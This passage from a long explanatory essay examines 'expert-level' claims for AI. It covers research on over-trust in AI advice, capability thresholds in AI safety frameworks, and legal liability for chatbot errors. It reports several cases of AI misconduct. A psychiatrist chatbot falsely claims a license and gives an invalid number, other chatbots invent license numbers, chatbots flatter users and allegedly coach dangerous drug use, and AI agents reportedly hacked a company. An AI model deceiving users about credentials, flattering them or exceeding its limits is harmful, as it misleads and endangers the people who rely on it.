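Without feedback, students were about as likely to follow an AI that had misled them four times as one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. With feedback, they adjusted a great deal, but a fifth still followed the AI that had always been wrong. In an earlier experiment that ended with a question people felt unsure about, 61% followed an AI they had just seen fail four times.

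The students did recognize some bad arguments. When they got no feedback and the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But they apparently didn't conclude from the bad arguments that the AI was unreliable.

People also trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record also helped the AI much more. Participants sided with the AI in 90% of the final disagreements after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. The researchers had introduced both only as "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI worked out that it was an AI. When trust is already this high, an impressive label may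 not raise it much further, but it might make people slower to lose it.

Commercial chatbots aren't normally instructed to argue for wrong answers, so these percentages don't show how often people believe their ordinary mistakes. Feedback probably still matters with these chatbots. A supervisor finds out how a resident's patients fared, but someone who asks an AI about a will may never learn whether the advice was good.

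### Do professionals catch the errors?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

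Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the recommendations they received contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The course evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors given flawed advice would have done better on their own.

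Experience gives some protection against accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The opening run of correct suggestions may have worked somewhat like a credential, but all the radiologists saw it, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

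In both experiments, the researchers made the AI wrong much more often than a good product would be. Harm is rarer when the AI makes fewer errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI for examining lung tissue, in which pathologists corrected an earlier mistake in 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses and became less accurate in 0.6%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which researchers searched doctors' notes and found no sign that the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

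Doctors also seem to respond to signs that an answer is supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that looks up medical sources and cites them. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers.

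In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A citation, like a credential, suggests that an answer has good authority behind it, and here specialists who had that impression often abandoned a correct answer. But the numbers are small, and the doctors who found the sources convincing may have been less confident to begin with.

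### Work that looks finished

Checking gets harder when an AI hands over a whole piece of work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a task that a large software company had used to test job applicants. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left, a limitation stated in the instructions.

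Without guidance, the agent made up a stand-in for "left the company" from some of the data, then used the same data to predict it. Its accuracy of about 90% therefore didn't show whether it could predict who actually left. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this error.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Those with more expertise in data science tended to break the task into parts and question the agent's assumptions, and they often ran out of time. Participants who trusted AI more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. People's stated willingness to delegate had little to do with how involved they stayed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are hypotheses because the study had only 20 participants.

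People can also misjudge their own work when an AI has helped with it. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did better but overestimated how well they had done, even though an accurate estimate would have earned them extra money. Most sent no more than one prompt per question, often pasting the question in and accepting the answer. People who knew more about AI were more overconfident. Someone who already thinks the answers are excellent has little reason to check them, however the company describes its model.

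### Do warnings help?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it advertised the model as an expert but also reminded people that it doesn't replace a professional. By then, though, chatbots had almost stopped including such reminders in their answers.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models from five companies. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer saying the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in 26.3% of its answers, and the 2025 models did so in 0.97%. Some of this drop could come from comparing different companies' models, but OpenAI's rate also fell, from 16.5% for GPT-4 to zero for GPT-4.5. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the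 models may still have given it often. Among models that interpreted medical images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers.

It isn't clear that users lost much protection. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice. A disclaimer appeared in ordinary type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Its placement made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But the measure is doubtful, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, and at no more than 3.40 when there was one. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made the AI seem more trustworthy.

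*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong". These warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

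The study could have missed a small effect, and a warning about factual errors might work better than one about flattery. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, but many still followed its wrong advice. A warning that applies to every answer gives people no particular reason to doubt any one of them. Doctors who found that CORA's sources didn't support its answer had such a reason, and nearly all of them resisted its mistakes.

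### When the checker is less reliable than the AI

Having people check more may not be enough. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, points out that human review works only if the reviewers are effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person who checks its answers corrects a share c of the wrong ones but spoils a share s of the right ones. The share of right answers after checking is

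a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is an improvement only if a is less than c / (c + s).

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) provides rough values for c and s. In the study, 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, each accepted or rejected AI recommendations on 21 written cases. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, but rejected only 50% of them, along with 16% of the right ones.

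If rejecting a wrong recommendation always led to the right decision, and rejecting a right one always led to a wrong decision, c would be 0.5 and s about 0.16. Checking would then help only if the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. These clinicians would raise accuracy from 60% to about 70%, but would lower it from 95% to about 82%.

The AI in this study was wrong more than half the time, so clinicians would probably reject fewer recommendations from a better one. The calculation also counts every error equally, but a hospital might accept a few more small mistakes to catch one that could kill a patient.

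The same problem appeared in the CORA study. The doctors got 70.8% of the answers right alone and 82.6% with CORA's help. But Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better still by accepting all its answers. They lost more correct answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They failed to adopt its correct answer 61 times when they were wrong, and gave up a correct answer 17 times when it was wrong.

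In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that doctors gained little from using a strong AI. In their trial of 50 doctors, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. AI improved doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors and AI together didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

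A JAMA essay on autonomous AI by Zeke Emanuel and three co-authors cites similar evidence from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the essay's medical evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of its four authors have financial interests in medical AI.

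The description "expert-level" could help a doctor who keeps overruling a more accurate system to trust it more. But knowing how often the system is right about cases like the one in front of her would help her more, because she could then rely on it where it is usually right and check it more closely elsewhere.

### Job grades in safety frameworks

AI companies also use human job grades to decide how closely to watch their own models. Their safety frameworks list the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions, and define some of them by comparing the model to people with particular credentials. Under these frameworks, a company should check a model more closely when it reaches a higher job grade, even though "expert-level" in an advertisement suggests that customers can check less.

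According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic set one threshold in March 2025 at "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work". In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

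The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a much higher threshold. A model reaches it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is a likely reason.

OpenAI has used a mid-career engineer as a similar yardstick. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability that "create new risks of severe harm", including AI self-improvement. The company revised the framework in April 2025 to focus on two levels of risk, "high" and "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

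OpenAI also sets research goals in terms of job grades. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks ..." (Fortune, 2026). The definition is more informative than the title because it specifies the kind of task and the supervision. OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would handle less well-defined tasks with less human direction.

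Job grades are easy to communicate. A board member or journalist who has never read a benchmark can picture what an intern does and understand why a company that could replace all its researchers would need tighter security. But it is hard to measure AI against job grades, because AI doesn't gain abilities in the same order people usually do. If a system chooses experiments well but mistakes lucky results for real improvements, one assessor could reasonably place it above entry level and another below. The job also changes, since a junior researcher who works with AI all day no longer does what a junior researcher did in 2024.

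Anthropic's policy also uses qualifications in a way that is easier to test. Its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is whether AI could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". Here the degree describes the user, so researchers can recruit such people and compare how they do on harmless substitute tasks with and without the AI. The threshold for novel weapons is harder to test, because it is whether a model could replace one of the "world-leading specialists" a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of these specialists, so hardly anyone could recruit enough of them for a fair human baseline.

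A threshold based on doubling the pace of progress avoids having to define a job, but a company that waited to observe the doubling would be reacting to a change that had already begun. Anthropic therefore also counts a doubling it expects, so deciding whether the threshold has been met again requires judgement.

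## Who answers when an AI described as an expert is wrong?

A patient whose doctor carelessly misses a blood clot can claim compensation, and the doctor's insurer will usually pay if the claim succeeds. Someone who gets the same wrong answer from a chatbot has no similarly established way to get compensation. In 2026 a state, an insurance company and several injured people or their families tried other legal approaches in American courts.

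### How a professional answers for a mistake

A doctor who agrees to treat a patient takes on a legal duty to her. If the treatment goes wrong, she can sue for malpractice, but she has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused her injury. She will normally lose if a competent doctor could have made the same wrong diagnosis with the same information. She usually needs another doctor to testify about what a competent one would have done.

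If a patient wins a malpractice suit, the doctor's insurance normally covers the damages, so she doesn't depend on the doctor's savings. The state medical board can also discipline the doctor or revoke the license, whether or not she sues. Lawyers answer to their clients in much the same way, although most states don't require them to carry insurance.

In practice, most injured patients get nothing from this system. Russell Localio and colleagues reported in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had filed a malpractice claim. Chatbot users therefore lack a protection that patients have but seldom use.

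### The same steps with a chatbot

| Step | A doctor misses the clot | A chatbot misses the clot |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Treating the patient creates one | The company's terms deny that it gives professional advice |
| Standard of care | What a competent doctor would have done | Unsettled: a doctor, a reference book and ordinary software are all possible comparisons |
| Cause | The patient must show that proper care would have helped | The same, but the company can also blame what the user typed |
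| Payment | Usually the doctor's insurer | The company, if it has the money and its limits on liability don't hold |
| Discipline | The board can revoke the license | There is no license to revoke, but a court can order the company to stop |

In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users not to rely on its output as "a substitute for professional advice" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. A hospital would struggle to limit its liability this way. In 1963 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had signed away his right to sue for negligence, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. A chatbot user could make the same argument, but OpenAI would reply that it wasn't offering treatment.

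The cause of a wrong answer is also harder to establish. The British medical trial found that users often leave out important details, and a company could blame the wrong answer on that. A doctor can't easily make the same excuse, because asking the right questions is part of the job.

When a professional uses the AI, most of the responsibility stays with the professional. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* tells psychologists to review and verify any AI-generated material they use, and warns that they could face allegations of negligence if they don't. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT.

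This arrangement gives the client someone to sue, and the professional has the same duty to check the AI even if the company calls it "expert-level". If an AI became clearly better than doctors at a particular diagnosis, a doctor might also have to explain why she overruled it.

### Claiming to hold a license

California has long made it a crime for unlicensed people to present themselves as doctors. A law known as AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the same idea to AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) contains two main rules:

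- California already prohibits certain terms that people might use "to indicate or imply possession of a license or certificate" in health care. Licensing boards can now enforce those prohibitions against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the terms in its "advertising or functionality".
- An AI system may not use a term, letter or phrase that "indicates or implies" that its care or advice "is being provided by a natural person in possession of the appropriate license".

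The word "functionality" extends the law to a chatbot's output as well as the company's statements to customers. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and a licensing board can ask a court to stop it.

Bruton, Fruth and colleagues at the law firm Smith Anderson think the law goes further. In *AI in Healthcare Faces New Guardrails Under California's AB 489*, they advise companies that the law restricts marketing terms such as "doctor-level", "clinician-guided" and "expert-backed" unless licensed professionals actually support the product.

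None of those terms appears in the act. "Clinician-guided" fits its wording best, because it implies that a licensed person is involved. "Doctor-level" fits less well. Most people will understand that an AI described this way isn't a doctor, so the phrase implies neither a license nor a person's involvement. The best argument for the firm's reading is that California already restricts the word "doctor" in advertisements and boards can now enforce that restriction against AI companies, but it is aimed at people who imply that they are physicians. "PhD-level" fits even less well, since a PhD isn't a license.

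Regulators don't agree on how much the law changed. In its advisory, the Board of Psychology reads the law broadly, as covering "clinical terminology" that could make a consumer believe an AI is acting as a licensed psychologist. That phrase isn't in the act, and a court wouldn't have to follow the board. Staff at the Medical Board of California thought the law added little, and wrote in the board's *Legislative Analysis* that existing law already prohibited this conduct in medicine.

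The firm's reading of the law is therefore doubtful, though still sensible to follow. A company that advertises a "doctor-level" chatbot in California probably isn't breaking AB 489, but it would risk a regulator arguing that it is, with each use of the phrase counted as a separate violation.

### Claiming to be as good as a professional

Anyone can check a chatbot's claim to be licensed in Pennsylvania by looking up the license, and find that the claim is false. But a company's claim that its chatbot is as good as a doctor could be true even though the chatbot has no license. In the United States, that comparison is mainly a matter for advertising law, under which companies are expected to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

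The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, has already brought a case over marketing that compared a product to a credentialed professional. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's, and had hired no lawyers to assess it. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether "robot lawyer" was deceptive. The final order, issued in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

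The order binds only DoNotPay, but the FTC could apply the same reasoning to "PhD-level". OpenAI's most likely defence would be that the phrase is puffery, the legal term for a boast so vague that no reasonable buyer would take it literally. Altman's promise of an expert "in anything, any area you need" sounds like such a boast. But OpenAI had also published the GPQA comparison with PhD holders, so the FTC could treat the phrase as a factual claim. A set of science questions would be poor evidence for "any area you need".

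### Seven states and AI therapy

Most of the states that have restricted AI therapy did so regardless of how good the AI is or what the company calls it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives details for the other five.

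| State | What the law restricts | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy without a licensed professional, and treatment decisions made by AI | 1 January 2027 |

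Tennessee's law concerns what an AI claims to be, so "ban" is too strong a word for it. Illinois restricts the service itself. A company there may not "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" through AI, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) that quotes the act. Such a law applies even if the AI is honestly labeled or has done well in a clinical trial.

Such laws guarantee that a patient in therapy has a licensed person to complain about. They could also deny help to people who can't afford a human therapist, if an AI turned out to be good at therapy. Vermont's law allows some ways to find out. Digital Health Insights reports that the law exempts approved research studies and lets professionals use certain AI tools if they review and approve the services first.

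Utah instead allows mental health chatbots as long as they tell people that they are software and protect what users confide in them, according to Quartz (2026). This respects the user's choice, but someone who gets bad advice may still have nobody to hold responsible, even if the chatbot disclosed that it was software.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Governor Josh Shapiro's office called the suit the first of its kind announced by an American governor.

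The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) sets out the state's allegations. An investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then told him it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a license number that was not valid for practising medicine there. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

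Pennsylvania argues that Character was practising medicine unlawfully, and asked the court to order the company to stop. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Its allegations about the company's conduct concern Emilie's profile and messages, and don't include a claim that Character advertised an "expert-level" model.

Character argues in its defence that its characters are fictional, that people use them for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, it also argues that a user who knows a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. The defence has some merit, since an actor who plays a psychiatrist isn't practising medicine, and Emilie's profile invites the user to play a part too. But it is weaker once a user sincerely asks whether the license is real,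 because the chatbot's answer then contradicts the disclaimer and is more specific. Experiments with general warnings suggest that many people would keep trusting the chatbot.

A bill in New York would limit this defence. It passed the state Senate in May 2026 and went to the Assembly. According to Dechert, it would stop companies from escaping liability just by telling users they are talking to a chatbot, and would set penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

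*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, also gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when a journalist asked. On some sites, the journalist had to write the description of a doctor himself, which makes the role-play defence more plausible there but doesn't explain why the software would invent an official number.

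Character filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed its troubles to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs alone might have been enough to bankrupt it, since the same article cites reporting by 404 Media that Character spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

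Character asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a buyer could generally run the same app without taking on the old claims, and the people who brought those claims would have to seek a share of whatever money is left.

A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid worth more than $32 million, Character announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

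Forty attorneys general have reserved the right to challenge the bankruptcy sale of Character.AI. They worry that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on use by minors (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). When a doctor goes bankrupt, patients can usually still claim on the doctor's insurance, and the doctor can't sell the medical license to someone else.

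### Patients who sued OpenAI

Several lawsuits filed in California in 2026 accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a license through ChatGPT. The claims below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He had symptoms of blood clots in his lungs for six weeks, and he alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, attributed them to something else and discouraged him from going to hospital. He survived but lost his job and his home. His eight claims include negligence and violations of consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case.

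The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI on 12 May. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs, but that a newer model began coaching him in 2024. They say that on the day he overdosed, it recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom and suggested adding Benadryl. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

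The family also relies on a state law that bars AI from appearing to give advice from a licensed professional, a description that matches AB 489. That claim faces at least two obstacles. AB 489 took effect only in January 2026, long after the alleged coaching began. It also gives enforcement to the licensing boards and doesn't mention lawsuits by private citizens.

In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In a fourth suit, a man says ChatGPT's advice about his mental health led to a crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

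OpenAI answered the Nelson family's suit by saying that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that the version he used is no longer available. The second point may be a reason not to order changes to today's product, but it doesn't settle whether the company should pay for past harm.

The first point raises the question of where information ends and medical practice begins. A doctor who tells a particular patient how much of a drug to take, and when to cut down, is treating that patient, while a reference book that lists the usual doses isn't treating anyone. The more a chatbot tailors its answer to one person, the less it resembles the book. If the parents can prove that the chatbot gave a personal tapering schedule, it would be hard to defend as general information.

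A plaintiffs' lawyer in the Winters case criticises OpenAI for promoting itself as "a reliable source of medical guidance". But neither the press release about that case nor Bloomberg Law's report on the Nelson suit mentions "PhD-level" or "expert-level". Lawyers might leave the phrases out because they have to show what caused the injury, and hundreds of private messages about a person's symptoms are much better evidence of that than a slogan he may never have heard. Both cases also concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released more than a year before Altman promised a "PhD-level expert".

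### An opponent's complaint about legal advice

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations of Nippon Life, an insurance company that sued OpenAI although it had never used ChatGPT itself. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her that she couldn't reopen it. She showed ChatGPT their correspondence and asked if she had been "gaslit", and it replied that she had. She then dismissed her lawyer and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one with an invented citation.

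Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts, and practising law without a license. For the license claim, the insurer relies on a nineteenth-century Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services seems a better fit, so the insurer could lose this claim without the court deciding whether an AI company can practise law.

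OpenAI defends ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice" for people without lawyers. It also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon Life's claims require. Kalish thinks the company wants to have it both ways. A tool can draft a good brief without intending anything, so the two positions are logically compatible. But it's awkward for a company to tell customers that using its product is like talking to an expert and then argue in court that the product has no knowledge.

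Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It also cites an incident report in which OpenAI described AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still undecided on 9 October. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that terms of use only partly protect a company, because the person harmed by a chatbot's advice may never have accepted them.

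### Suing over a defective product

Product liability avoids the question of whether a chatbot can practise a profession. Someone injured by a ladder has to show that it was defective and that the defect injured her. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer owed her a professional's duty, and often doesn't have to show that it was careless. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning, and the Nelson family alleges both.

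The main difficulty is that courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook to wild mushrooms. The court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book, partly because the threat of such lawsuits could deter people from publishing. But it suggested that product liability might cover software that fails to do what its designers intended.

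A chatbot is software, but its output is mostly text, so each side can find support in that ruling. AI companies can also argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument from Character.AI. She let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The company and the family later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

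Whether a complaint is about information or design could decide a patient's case. A claim that ChatGPT gave the wrong dose sounds like a complaint about information, but it sounds more like one about design if the patient claims that OpenAI built a system that stopped refusing dangerous requests or agreed with users too readily.

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive settles part of this question. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't need to prove carelessness, and a company can't use its terms to exclude liability. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult and the person shows that a defect is likely.

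The directive still distinguishes software from information. In 2021, Europe's highest court ruled on a case similar to the mushroom case, in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, like the horseradish column, rather than faulty software.

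Product liability is also where a phrase like "PhD-level" could matter most. Under one test used in California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the European directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account how the company presented it. A company that tells the public its chatbot is an expert may find it harder to argue later that nobody should have expected expert advice. A prominent warning would count in the company's favour, so a court might have to weigh the warning against the claim of expertise.

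But product liability mostly covers injury and property damage. The European directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and data loss, but not purely financial losses, and American law generally has a similar limit. Product liability might therefore help someone like Winters, but a person who lost a good settlement or paid a tax penalty because of a chatbot's advice would need another basis for a claim, although she could have sued a lawyer or an accountant for the same mistake.

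## Could an AI earn a credential, or is there a better description?

It's easier to hold a doctor responsible than a chatbot, partly because the doctor had to get a license before treating anyone. Some physicians and health policy researchers want AI systems to be licensed in a similar way, which would turn a loose comparison with doctors into a legal status. Others would rather describe the tasks AI can do than grade it like a person.

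### Licensing software like a clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), which argues that large language models strain this approach. A regulator can test how well a program finds fractures on X-rays because that is its only task, but a language model might answer questions about fractures, chest pain and chemotherapy. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains that such models probably meet the legal definition of a medical device but remain largely unregulated.

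Bressman and his co-authors favour licensing these systems, arguing that they work more like clinicians than like traditional devices. An article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out their reasoning. An editorial in the journal that published their proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), calls it "a clever thought experiment" and describes the license as one for "advanced practitioners". Human advanced practitioners include nurse practitioners, who in some states can prescribe only under an agreement with a physician. An AI with a similar license could do much of a doctor's work, but less independently.

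Zeke Emanuel, who co-wrote the JAMA essay about autonomous AI, has since endorsed the idea with Alon Bergman and Bob Wachter. According to Penn LDI, they consider licensing especially important for systems that set their own goals and carry out plans without supervision. *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, 2025), published in The Lancet, also proposes certifying AI systems that can handle many kinds of medical task.

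Someone would have to run the exams and decide which systems pass. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from an advocacy group, would give the job to a new state board of technologists and clinicians. The board would distinguish AI that only informs people from AI that acts on its own, and preventive care from critical care. The model law would also forbid using the rules to protect the incomes of human professionals. Protectionism is a reasonable worry, since economists have often found that licensing raises prices without clearly raising quality. But a board too eager to avoid it could approve a system too early.

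No one has settled the pass mark either. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

### Utah's first AI prescriber

Utah has allowed an AI to renew prescriptions without setting up a licensing system for it. The state's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials set aside certain rules so that a company can test a product. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs at $4 each. Utah promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription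 Renewals* (2026).

Legally, this is closer to a promise not to punish than to a license. Bressman thinks the distinction hardly matters, and told the Associated Press that Utah had crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses the state's human doctors, had no part in the decision. In a letter of 20 April, it complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards and recommended suspending the program. When Perrone reported on the program in July, a panel of five AI specialists oversaw it, none of them a doctor. In its reply to the letter, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that each agreement was "a controlled test" and that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

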